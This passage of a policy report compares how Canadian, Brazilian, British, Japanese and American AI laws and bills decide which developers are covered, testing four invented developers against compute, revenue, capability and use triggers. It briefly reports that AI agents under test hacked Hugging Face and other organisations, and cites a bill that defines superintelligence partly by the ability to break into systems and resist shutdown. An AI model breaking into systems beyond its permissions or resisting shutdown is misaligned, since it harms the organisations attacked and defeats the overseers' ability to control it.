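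In response to the October outline, the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) objected that the government still had not said how much risk made a system high-impact, and that the list was vague and open-ended. The November text made the first objection less important, since a listed use counted whatever its risk, but the classes were still very broad. In March 2024 an industry letter to the committee, *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), objected to the word "services" in the second class. This objection seems justified, because the class, read literally, covers software that decides which customer a hairdresser sees first. ISED answered that a low-risk use would need only minimal mitigation, but the software's supplier would still have had to assess the system and keep records.

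### General-purpose systems without a compute threshold

The government tabled AIDA five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A list of uses fits a chatbot badly because people use it for almost anything, so the amendments added separate duties for a "general-purpose system", meaning one designed to be used or adapted for many fields and purposes, including some its developer had not thought of.

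Before first making such a system available, the developer would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures to reduce the risks, test whether those measures worked and build in features for human oversight. It would also have had to make its "best efforts" to let the public recognise text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. A qualified third party would then have checked the developer's compliance, which the amendments did not require for high-impact systems.

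The definition of a general-purpose system in AIDA's proposed amendments doesn't depend on compute, cost, revenue or capability, and ISED's explanation doesn't mention a compute threshold. The same basic duties would therefore have applied to a start-up's small multi-purpose chatbot and to GPT-4. ISED justified the duties by the broad range of uses and the scale at which such systems operate, and was particularly worried about synthetic media. Compute thresholds were already known by then, since Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which included one, four weeks earlier. The amendments did allow separate regulations for different types of general-purpose system, so the government could have introduced a threshold later.

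### After AIDA

Bill C-27 lapsed with the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025, according to KYE Protocol's compliance checklist *AIDA*. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and bills that have not passed normally lapse.

The government has not proposed another general AI law. Bill C-34, which it introduced on 10 June 2026, covers one kind of product, AI chatbots. It would impose a "duty to act responsibly" on the companies behind them, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that the companies would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

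Bill C-34 became more urgent in September, when a magazine reported that ChatGPT had coached a woman who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Prime Minister Mark Carney then said Parliament would address AI safety during the session, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or something new. C-34 was still before Parliament at the end of September.

The government has also proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission that could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*. In July the government opened a consultation on the transparency of AI systems, BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026) reports. None of these plans replaces AIDA's list of uses. C-34 as reported would not cover software that only ranks job applicants, because that software isn't a chatbot.

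### What Brazil's Senate passed

The Brazilian Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill sorts AI systems into risk levels by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. The Senate text bans some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and classifies others as high-risk, including recruitment, medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*.

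According to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados, companies must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, test and document them, reduce bias and define the degree of human supervision. People affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask for an explanation, contest it and have a person review it.

The list of high-risk systems can grow, and would be published by the SIA, a network of regulators coordinated by the data protection authority. According to Congresso em Foco, the underlying test is whether a system could adversely affect people or groups. This test resembles the Canadian cabinet's criteria and is just as hard to apply to borderline cases.

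Brazil's bill also has a separate category for general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk", which it defines as potential harmful effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Developers of these systems must describe the model, document its risks and summarise its training data. A Senado Federal committee record also lists technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the Brazilian definition gives no figure, so a developer can't tell from its training plan whether these duties will apply.

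### What the Senate took out

An earlier attempt to vote on the bill in committee failed. Brasil de Fato attributes this to lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, CNI, and to resistance from right-wing parties. According to the Senado Federal rapporteur's report, three senators proposed removing systems used in internet applications from the high-risk list. This change would mainly benefit online platforms.

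The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, also deleted two provisions on "information integrity" at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reports. One had required whoever classified a system to consider its risks to information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process. Without it, regulators would have less basis for later adding a social media ranking system to the high-risk list. The platforms had an obvious interest in this change, but the direct evidence is of pressure from politicians. Canada's amendments, by contrast, named content ranking as a high-impact use.

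### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Aguinaldo Ribeiro has been the Chamber's rapporteur since May 2025. That August he planned to keep the Senate's risk levels and hold a vote by the end of the year, according to Tele.Síntese's *Relator do PL da IA quer incorporar o ReData* (2025). By May 2026 he had told reporters that he would instead remove the risk classification from the bill and leave it to regulators. His reason, quoted in Folha de Pernambuco, was that a technology may be high-risk when new and stop being so once people have tested and controlled it.

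This would take Brazil close to Canada's position in 2022, with duties in the law and the definition left for later. His point about changing risk is reasonable, but the Senate text already lets regulators update the list. Without a starting list in the bill, an employer couldn't tell from the law alone whether its recruitment software was covered.

Ribeiro was due to present his text on 9 June. That day the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). In July, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the elections.

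The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that on 5 November the Chamber's record still showed no opinion from Ribeiro and no date for a vote. Six days later he was still calling for flexible rules that could change often, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). No opinion or vote appears to have followed by early December, so the Senate's definitions formally stand.

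Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so companies are unlikely to have duties for high-risk systems before the end of 2028.

Brazilian lawmakers do use a size test in a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which the Chamber passed on 3 December. According to O Liberal's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais*, the bill covers technology companies with revenue above 5 billion reais in Brazil or 50 billion worldwide, but only if they also have six characteristics, such as substantial market power. Revenue makes more sense as a test in that bill because it addresses companies' power over a market.

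### A small model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company trains a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. By the standard formula, its training compute is

6 × 10^8 × (2 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

or about 80 million times less than 10^26. One H100 could do the training in under an hour, for less than $2. The software company sells the model to employers as a tool that ranks applicants.

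Canada's amended AIDA would have covered a tool that ranks job applicants as an employment system, a use ISED gave as an example. The company that made the tool would have had to assess and reduce the risk of biased rankings, test its measures for doing so, and write a manual. An employer using the tool would have had to oversee it, publish a description of how it used it, and stop using it if it caused serious harm. Having a recruiter make the final choice would not clearly have exempted the tool, because the class covered any use "in matters relating to" employment decisions. Korea's guidelines, by contrast, generally exempt systems whose output a person seriously reviews. AIDA would have applied only to international and interprovincial trade, however, so it might not have covered a tool that an Ontario firm built and used entirely within the province.

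Brazil's Senate text also covers the tool, because it classifies recruitment as high-risk. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and a human review. If Ribeiro removes the classification, regulators will decide the tool's status. A separate bill on AI at work would require auditable, non-discriminatory criteria for hiring and promotion. A Chamber committee has approved it, according to Clic Portela's *Comissão aprova regras para uso de IA no ambiente de trabalho*, but it still has to pass other committees.

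Now suppose an AI lab uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 250 million times as much, to train a model that it sells only as a programming tool. Programming is not one of Canada's seven classes. The lab could also argue that the model was designed for one field and so wasn't general-purpose. If that argument succeeded, the lab would have had none of AIDA's main duties, however good the model was at breaking into computers. In Brazil, the lab would have to make a preliminary assessment of a generative model, but the extra documentation would depend on whether the model's impact on fundamental rights was "significant".

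A general chatbot of the same size would not have escaped in Canada, since the general-purpose duties would have applied before its release.

In a third, harder case, an employer skips the specialised tool and pastes 200 CVs into that general chatbot. AIDA's definition depended on a system's "intended" uses but didn't specify whose intention counted. ISED expected developers to take measures against high-impact uses they didn't intend, so much of the burden of detecting recruitment among millions of conversations would have fallen on them.

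### For and against use-based criteria

The job-ranking tool is the best argument for regulating by use. Discrimination in hiring depends on how the employer uses a model, and no workable compute threshold could cover a model that costs $2 to train. A historian could use the same model to sort old CVs without harming anyone. According to the record on openparliament.ca, a witness told the Canadian committee that the concern was "a system used in a high-impact context" and not a high-impact system as such.

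A list of uses is also less likely than a compute threshold to become outdated as algorithms improve, because those improvements don't change what counts as recruitment. Regulators who know a field can also apply the rules there. Under the model Ribeiro described in 2025, Brazil's health agency, Anvisa, would handle medical AI while the data protection authority coordinated.

The main objection to setting obligations by use is that the duties start too late for general-purpose models. AIDA's amendments would have applied only once someone made a system available or used it in trade, and ISED explained that companies would not have to show compliance during research and development. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the company Hugging Face. The amended AIDA, had it been in force, would probably not have required OpenAI to do anything about a model it had not yet released.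 A compute threshold can impose duties from the day a developer plans a training run.

Obligations based on a listed use begin only when someone puts the model to that use, and an employer has no reason to check whether the model behind its ranking tool could help someone make a pathogen. Canada's general-purpose duties would have partly addressed this by requiring tests before release. They would also have imposed a heavy burden, because every small multi-purpose system would have needed the same outside assessment. A compute threshold within that category could have exempted most of these small systems.

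Canada's government now supports testing AI models before companies release them. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with other G7 countries a "technology stability board" that would do this testing, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board does not exist yet, and the published plans don't cover which models it would test.

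## Why the United Kingdom and Japan set no compute threshold

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 covers AI companies of every size without a compute threshold. A government might set no threshold because it doubts that compute is a good measure of risk, because it is reluctant to pass any binding law on AI, or because it prefers to leave AI to the regulators of the sectors where people use it. British and Japanese policy documents show a lot of reluctance to legislate and a preference for sector rules, but very little doubt that compute is a good measure of risk.

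### The British idea of a "compound threshold"

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the British government's approach in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the government told those regulators to take a light-touch approach and govern AI at the point of use, and avoided regulating the technology or its infrastructure directly. A compute threshold would have had no role in that system, since the risk depended on where and how people used AI.

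By February 2024 the government thought this approach had a gap. Its consultation response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), concerns "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. No single regulator's remit covers such a model. In DSIT's hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that discriminates against an applicant. The tool's maker built it on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment data. Under equality law, usually only the accountancy firm can be held liable, although it may know nothing about how the model works.

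The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued for future binding duties on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It proposed to identify these companies with "dynamic thresholds" based on forecasts of capability, using training compute and benchmark tests in certain risk areas as proxies. DSIT thought the combination could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being, but it asked experts whether compute was a useful proxy "for now".

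DSIT gave no figures and left open what it called a "compound threshold". If the two conditions were 10^26 FLOP and a benchmark score equal to that of the best models, an efficient model might reach the score with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while a poorly designed one might use 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fall short. A test that required both conditions would cover neither model, and one that required either condition would cover both. Forecasting the benchmark score would also have raised the same difficulty as SB 1047's benchmark clause.

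The government was not ready to legislate, however. It feared that binding rules introduced too early would miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. DSIT wrote that the government would consider legislation only if:

- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively;
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
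- it had found targeted measures that would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the case for new duties but warned that waiting risked "unnecessary delays". The condition on voluntary measures was especially hard to apply, because the government relied partly on the companies to tell it whether those measures were working.

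### The bill that never arrived

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not list an AI bill. It has not published a draft since, so it is unknown what criteria would bring a company or model under the rules.

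One clue to the bill's trigger comes from a UK Parliament transcript, in which a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The Biden administration also aimed to cover future models rather than current ones when it set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

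Growth policy was one reason for the delay. In January 2025 the UK government, responding to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, committed to expanding publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented AI as a way to boost growth and transform public services. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had also delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration on AI. Both are reasons to delay any AI bill, whether or not it set a compute threshold.

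In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the government would publish its consultation on the bill, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. Asked for a timetable in January 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer that the government "does not speculate on legislation" for future sessions. In another answer in February, he said that "the vast majority of AI systems" should be regulated at the point of use. He clearly preferred sector rules, but his wording leaves room for an exception for the most powerful models, as DSIT had proposed two years earlier.

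This preference also has support outside the government. In a June 2026 debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, backed principles applied by existing regulators and opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* considers the sector approach adaptable, but says many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to carry it out.

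The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In October, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

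The cyber bill covers organisations based on the services they provide. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers. A hospital might therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent, while the company that trained the agent would not. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, similarly objected that the plans included no obligation on AI developers and no timetable. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims".

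Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, gave a stronger warning on 30 November, telling MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He announced an international agreement, a new cabinet committee and requests for companies to be transparent, but the 10 Downing Street account mentions no frontier AI bill.

### Bills from outside the government

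Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would create an AI authority and require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer. This requirement would apply regardless of compute, capability or business size, so a two-person shop that answered customers with a chatbot would need an AI officer just as OpenAI would. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) argues for a "cross-cutting, principles-based" law to replace the current voluntary and partial approach. His bill would remove the gaps between regulators, but it would do so by giving duties to a huge number of businesses that pose little risk.

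In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a much narrower proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems", according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, so the bill targets a level of capability. Such a ban has to stop a project before the system exists, so regulators would need an early sign, such as planned training compute or the developer's stated aims.

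The bill is unlikely to become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider it the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

A Commons committee made a third proposal in November. Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A new regulator could pause high-risk training or prohibit a release. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body.

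The word "designated" leaves open most of the criteria that would trigger the duties. The committee lists the lack of definitions for harms and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in British safeguards. It also wants the duties to apply during development, and benchmarks alone would come too late for that. DSIT's combination of compute and benchmarks could fill that gap.

### Japan's designation proposal

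Japan also considered special duties for the largest developers. In February 2024, a working group in the Liberal Democratic Party, which led the government, published an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Under the outline, the government would have designated companies developing foundation models of a certain scale and purpose as "specified AI foundation model developers". These companies would have had to test their models for serious risks, share information about them and report to the government on their compliance. The government could have ordered corrections and imposed penalties.

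The outline set no compute figure. "Scale" could have meant training compute, parameters or something else, and the condition about a model's purpose could have excluded some specialised models. Small developers would not have had to work out whether the law covered them, because they would have had no special duties until the government designated them. But the government would have needed to learn about a dangerous model before it could designate the developer, and companies had little reason to come forward.

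Japan's government chose a softer law. In an interim report of February 2025, an expert study group recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary guidelines where possible, and adding regulation only where companies' own efforts would not be enough. But the group saw a need for a law letting the government ask companies in Japan and abroad for information. When it presented the bill, the government explained that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology.

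Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures. A local bank that uses a chatbot and a lab that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP therefore have the same basic duty to cooperate. The government issues guidelines, and it can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance and advice to the companies involved. The act contains no fines.

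The act hardly needs a threshold because its duty is light and requires no costly audits or safety frameworks. Its drafters did not have to answer the technical case against fixed thresholds, which DeepSeek-V3 had recently strengthened. The official reasons suggest that the government was reluctant to impose binding rules and preferred to use existing law, including sector rules. They do not show that it rejected the party's proposal because it distrusted compute as a criterion. The cabinet's first AI plan under the act, adopted in December 2025, kept the emphasis on growth and aimed to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

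### Access that depends on goodwill

Critics of the British approach argue that without a law the government can examine a new model only if the developer agrees. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies pledged to give the AI Safety Institute priority access to their models. By May 2024, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

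AISI has since tested many frontier models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). This voluntary access has been useful but fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The first time, Anthropic did not explain why it withheld the latest version of its Mythos model, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

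Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when the government's safety assessment differs from their own. DSIT had warned in 2024 that commercial incentives might not always match the public good and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more companies built highly capable models.

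These are strong arguments for a legal duty, but a compute threshold alone would not create one. California's SB 53 has a threshold but gives the state no general right to test models before release. Britain would need a legal power to demand access and a way to decide which developers it covers, such as compute, benchmarks or designation by a minister.

A British law might also not have prevented the September interruption, which followed a request from the American government. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU does with its own duties. That would give the companies a commercial reason to cooperate, but some might delay their British releases instead. Such a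 law would also put Britain in direct conflict with Washington, which ministers have tried to avoid since early 2025.

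## Four developers tested against every trigger

The table compares the main triggers, with the early and final versions of California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act in separate rows. The United Kingdom has no row because it has no such law.

Three pending American bills in the table set no threshold in FLOP. Michigan's HB 4668 uses a developer's spending on compute, according to CSIS. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, combines training cost with sales, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, according to Crowell & Moring.

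| Instrument | Date | Status, December 2026 | Compute (FLOP) | Cost or revenue | Capability | Use | How the conditions join | Who can change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110, models | Oct 2023 | Revoked | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | – | Definition, role unclear | – | Either number | Commerce Department |
| US Order 14110, clusters | Oct 2023 | Revoked | 10^20 FLOP/s, fast links, one site | – | – | – | All three | Commerce Department |
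| US rule on chips abroad | Nov 2026 | In force | Over 12 million TPP | – | – | Recommendation systems exempt | Capacity and customer's home country | BIS |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 2024 | In force | Over 10^25 | – | High-impact capabilities | – | Compute creates a presumption of capability; designation possible | Commission |
| SB 1047, early | Apr 2024 | Replaced | Over 10^26 | – | Benchmarks of a 2024 model at 10^26 | – | Either | Legislature |
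| SB 1047, final | Aug 2024 | Vetoed | Over 10^26 | Over $100m for the run | – | – | Both | State agency, compute only |
| California SB 53 | Sept 2025 | In force | Over 10^26 | Over $500m revenue | – | – | Compute for light duties, both for full | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, early | June 2025 | Replaced | Over 10^26 | Over $100m per model and in total | Distilled models like their teacher, over $5m | – | All; separate route for distilled models | Legislature |
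| RAISE Act, amended | 2026 | Starts Jan 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500m revenue | – | – | As SB 53 | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Starts Jan 2027, in stages | Over 10^26 | Over $500m revenue | – | – | As SB 53 | Legislature |
| Michigan HB 4668 | 2025 | Pending | – | Over $5m per model, $100m in 12 months | – | – | Both | Legislature |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sept 2025 | Pending | Over 10^26 | – | – | – | One condition | Congress |
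| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | Split up | Over 10^26 | Over $50m revenue; upper tier $500m | – | – | Both | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Pending | Over 10^26 | Over three years: $50m revenue and $1bn AI spending; top tier $5bn and $10bn | – | – | Compute for lowest tier, all three for others | Under Secretary, upwards only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Pending | – | Over $100m to train, $500m earned from the system | – | System on offer to others | All | Congress |
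| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sept 2026 | Pending | – | – | Speeding up AI research, break-ins, resisting shutdown | – | List of abilities | Congress |
| South Korea, compute track | Jan 2026 | In force | At least 10^26 | – | State of the art, serious risk | – | All three | Government |
| South Korea, high impact | Jan 2026 | In force | – | – | – | Ten fields | Field and significant effect | Government |
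| Canada's AIDA, amended | Nov 2023 | Lapsed | – | – | – | Seven classes, or general-purpose | Either | Cabinet |
| Brazil's bill, Senate text | Dec 2024 | In the lower house | – | – | "Systemic risk", no figure | High-risk list | Either | Regulators, for the list |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | In force | – | – | – | Any business with AI | One condition | Parliament |

### The results

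Consider four invented developers:

- **A** trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI development in three years.
- **B** trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $150 million, earns $30 million a year and has spent $3 billion in three years.
- **C** trained a near-frontier model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for $6 million, much as DeepSeek did with V3.
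- **D** sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on a small model.

This section assumes that all four sell their products everywhere, that the training costs reflect market prices, and that A, B and C have general-purpose models. C did not distil its model from a larger one. A's description omits its training cost, but even at B's low price per operation, that cost would be about $375 million.

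| Trigger | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, models | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed | Presumed | Designation possible | No |
| SB 1047, early | Covered | Covered | Possibly | No |
| SB 1047, final | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| RAISE Act, early | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois | Upper tier | Lower tier | No | No |
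| Michigan HB 4668 | Covered | Covered, if it trained the model this year | Only if it spends far more on other models | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| June 2026 federal draft | Upper tier | Exempt | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Probably, by compute | Probably, by compute | No | Probably, by use |
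| Canada's AIDA, amended | General-purpose | General-purpose | General-purpose | Employment class |
| Brazil, Senate text | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | High-risk |

Japan's act gives all four the same light duty to cooperate with the government.

### B and the money tests

A large, rich developer like A falls under nearly every law and bill, so B better shows how the American texts differ. The final SB 1047 covers B because B's training run cost more than $100 million. SB 53 places B in the lower tier, which requires no safety framework, because B's revenue is far below $500 million.

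B would have had no duties under the June draft because its annual revenue was below the minimum. The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, counts revenue over 36 months, and B's $90 million in that period is enough. Because B has also spent more than $1 billion on development, it would need a safety framework and a yearly audit.

Changing one of B's figures at a time shows which condition matters under each text:

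| Change to B | Final SB 1047, early RAISE Act | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Covered | Lower tier | Large | Presumed |
| Training compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Presumed |
| Training cost of $90 million | Exempt | Lower tier | Large | Presumed |
| Revenue of $600 million a year | Covered | Upper tier | Large | Presumed |
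| Revenue of $15 million a year | Covered | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Presumed |
| AI spending of $900 million in three years | Covered | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Presumed |

Reducing compute is the only single change that would exempt B from every American law and bill in this table. A cheaper run would exempt B only from the two texts with a cost test, neither of which took effect. A run of B's size would cost less than $100 million only if H100s rented for under 71 cents an hour each, assuming 40% utilisation.

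If B's annual revenue were $15 million instead of $30 million, the FRONTIER Act would no longer require it to have a framework or an audit, even though it would still be spending $1 billion a year on development. A lab that spent the same amount but had just started selling its models, at $30 million a year, would take about 20 months to pass $50 million in total revenue.

B's revenue is far below the threshold in Anthropic's framework, so its coverage depends on the alternative condition, which Baker Botts gives as annual research spending above $1 billion. B's research spending averaged exactly $1 billion over the three years, so B is exempt if it spent the same amount each year. If its spending instead rose from $500 million to $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the framework would cover it in the third year.

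A trigger based on company value could also cover a lab that lives on investors' money. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain federal charters, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). B is very probably worth that much, since investors have financed almost $3 billion of its spending. But a valuation depends on what investors expect, and it can fall while the company's models stay just as dangerous.

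### A just below the compute threshold

If A had trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no duties under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act, despite its $20 billion in annual revenue. These laws and bills apply financial criteria only to companies that already meet the compute threshold.

Two bills would still cover Developer A. At $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $126 million, enough to meet Michigan's test and the training-cost half of the Kill Switch Act's test. This is an advantage of using cost without a compute threshold, though cheaper chips would eventually bring the cost of such a run below $100 million.

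The Kill Switch Act applies only if the operator earned $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model could be exempt in its first year if it counts as a new system. If "system" means a whole product such as a chatbot, the product's earlier sales might count. The bill also covers only systems offered to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but as Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

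A's spending matters only under the FRONTIER Act. If A had spent $9 billion over three years instead of $30 billion, it would be in the large tier instead of the very large one and would not need independent verification, however much it earned.

### What could cover C

C would have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act even if its revenue rose to $20 billion a year, because its model's training compute is far below 10^26 FLOP. At its current cost per operation, C would have to spend about $18 million on a training run to reach the EU's presumption threshold and about $180 million to reach the American threshold.

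The European Commission can designate C's model without waiting for a larger training run. C could argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities because it is slightly behind the best, but the Commission may also consider the model's impact, including its reach among European businesses.

It is harder to tell whether SB 1047's early benchmark clause would have covered C. At the nine-month halving rate cited earlier, matching the clause's fixed 2024 standard would take about 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, three times what C used. A run of C's size with typical methods would not match it until early 2028. But C's developer knows its methods are unusually efficient and may have had good reason to expect a better result. The clause didn't make clear whether to base the expected result on the developer's own methods or the industry average.

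Michigan's bill is the most likely of the pending state bills to cover a company like C. C's model passes the $5 million test, so coverage depends on whether C developed more than $100 million worth of models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks this condition may be an attempt to count the experiments that led to DeepSeek's R1 as well as its final training run. C could be covered after one expensive year of research if the final text counts experiments, but would need 17 models at $6 million each if it counts only finished models.

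The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could cover C regardless of its compute, cost or revenue. Crowell & Moring's list of the bill's criteria includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Agents that OpenAI was testing had already broken into Hugging Face, so existing systems meet part of this definition. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, so who counts as "advanced" is an urgent question.

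A law can also use the number of users as a trigger. The expired AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have covered C once enough people used its model, however little compute the training took.

C's chip supplier may have duties even if C has none. Suppose C is a Chinese company that rents 2,048 H800s in Malaysia, the same number DeepSeek used for V3. At about 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit in the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, so the exporter or data centre would need a licence. Order 14110's cluster threshold was irrelevant to C, and even B might not have reached it, depending on how quickly it trained its model. At 40% utilisation, B could finish in 90 days on about 65,000 H100s, too few to report, but finishing in under 58 days would require a cluster above the threshold.

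### Why only use matters for D

If D's revenue grew to $20 billion, it would still meet no American trigger in the table. D has duties because its tool is used for recruitment, and it would lose them if it sold the same model only for a purpose that no law lists. The result is the same under the EU's act, which separately lists recruitment as a high-risk use, although D's model is far too small for the systemic-risk rules.

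Korea's rules are the most sensitive to what D's customers do, because serious human review generally takes a tool out of the high-impact track.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves states the most room to regulate D. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill preserves state laws on the use and deployment of AI. A state could therefore regulate D's hiring tool even if it could no longer set its own audit rules for A.

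### Where published comparisons disagree

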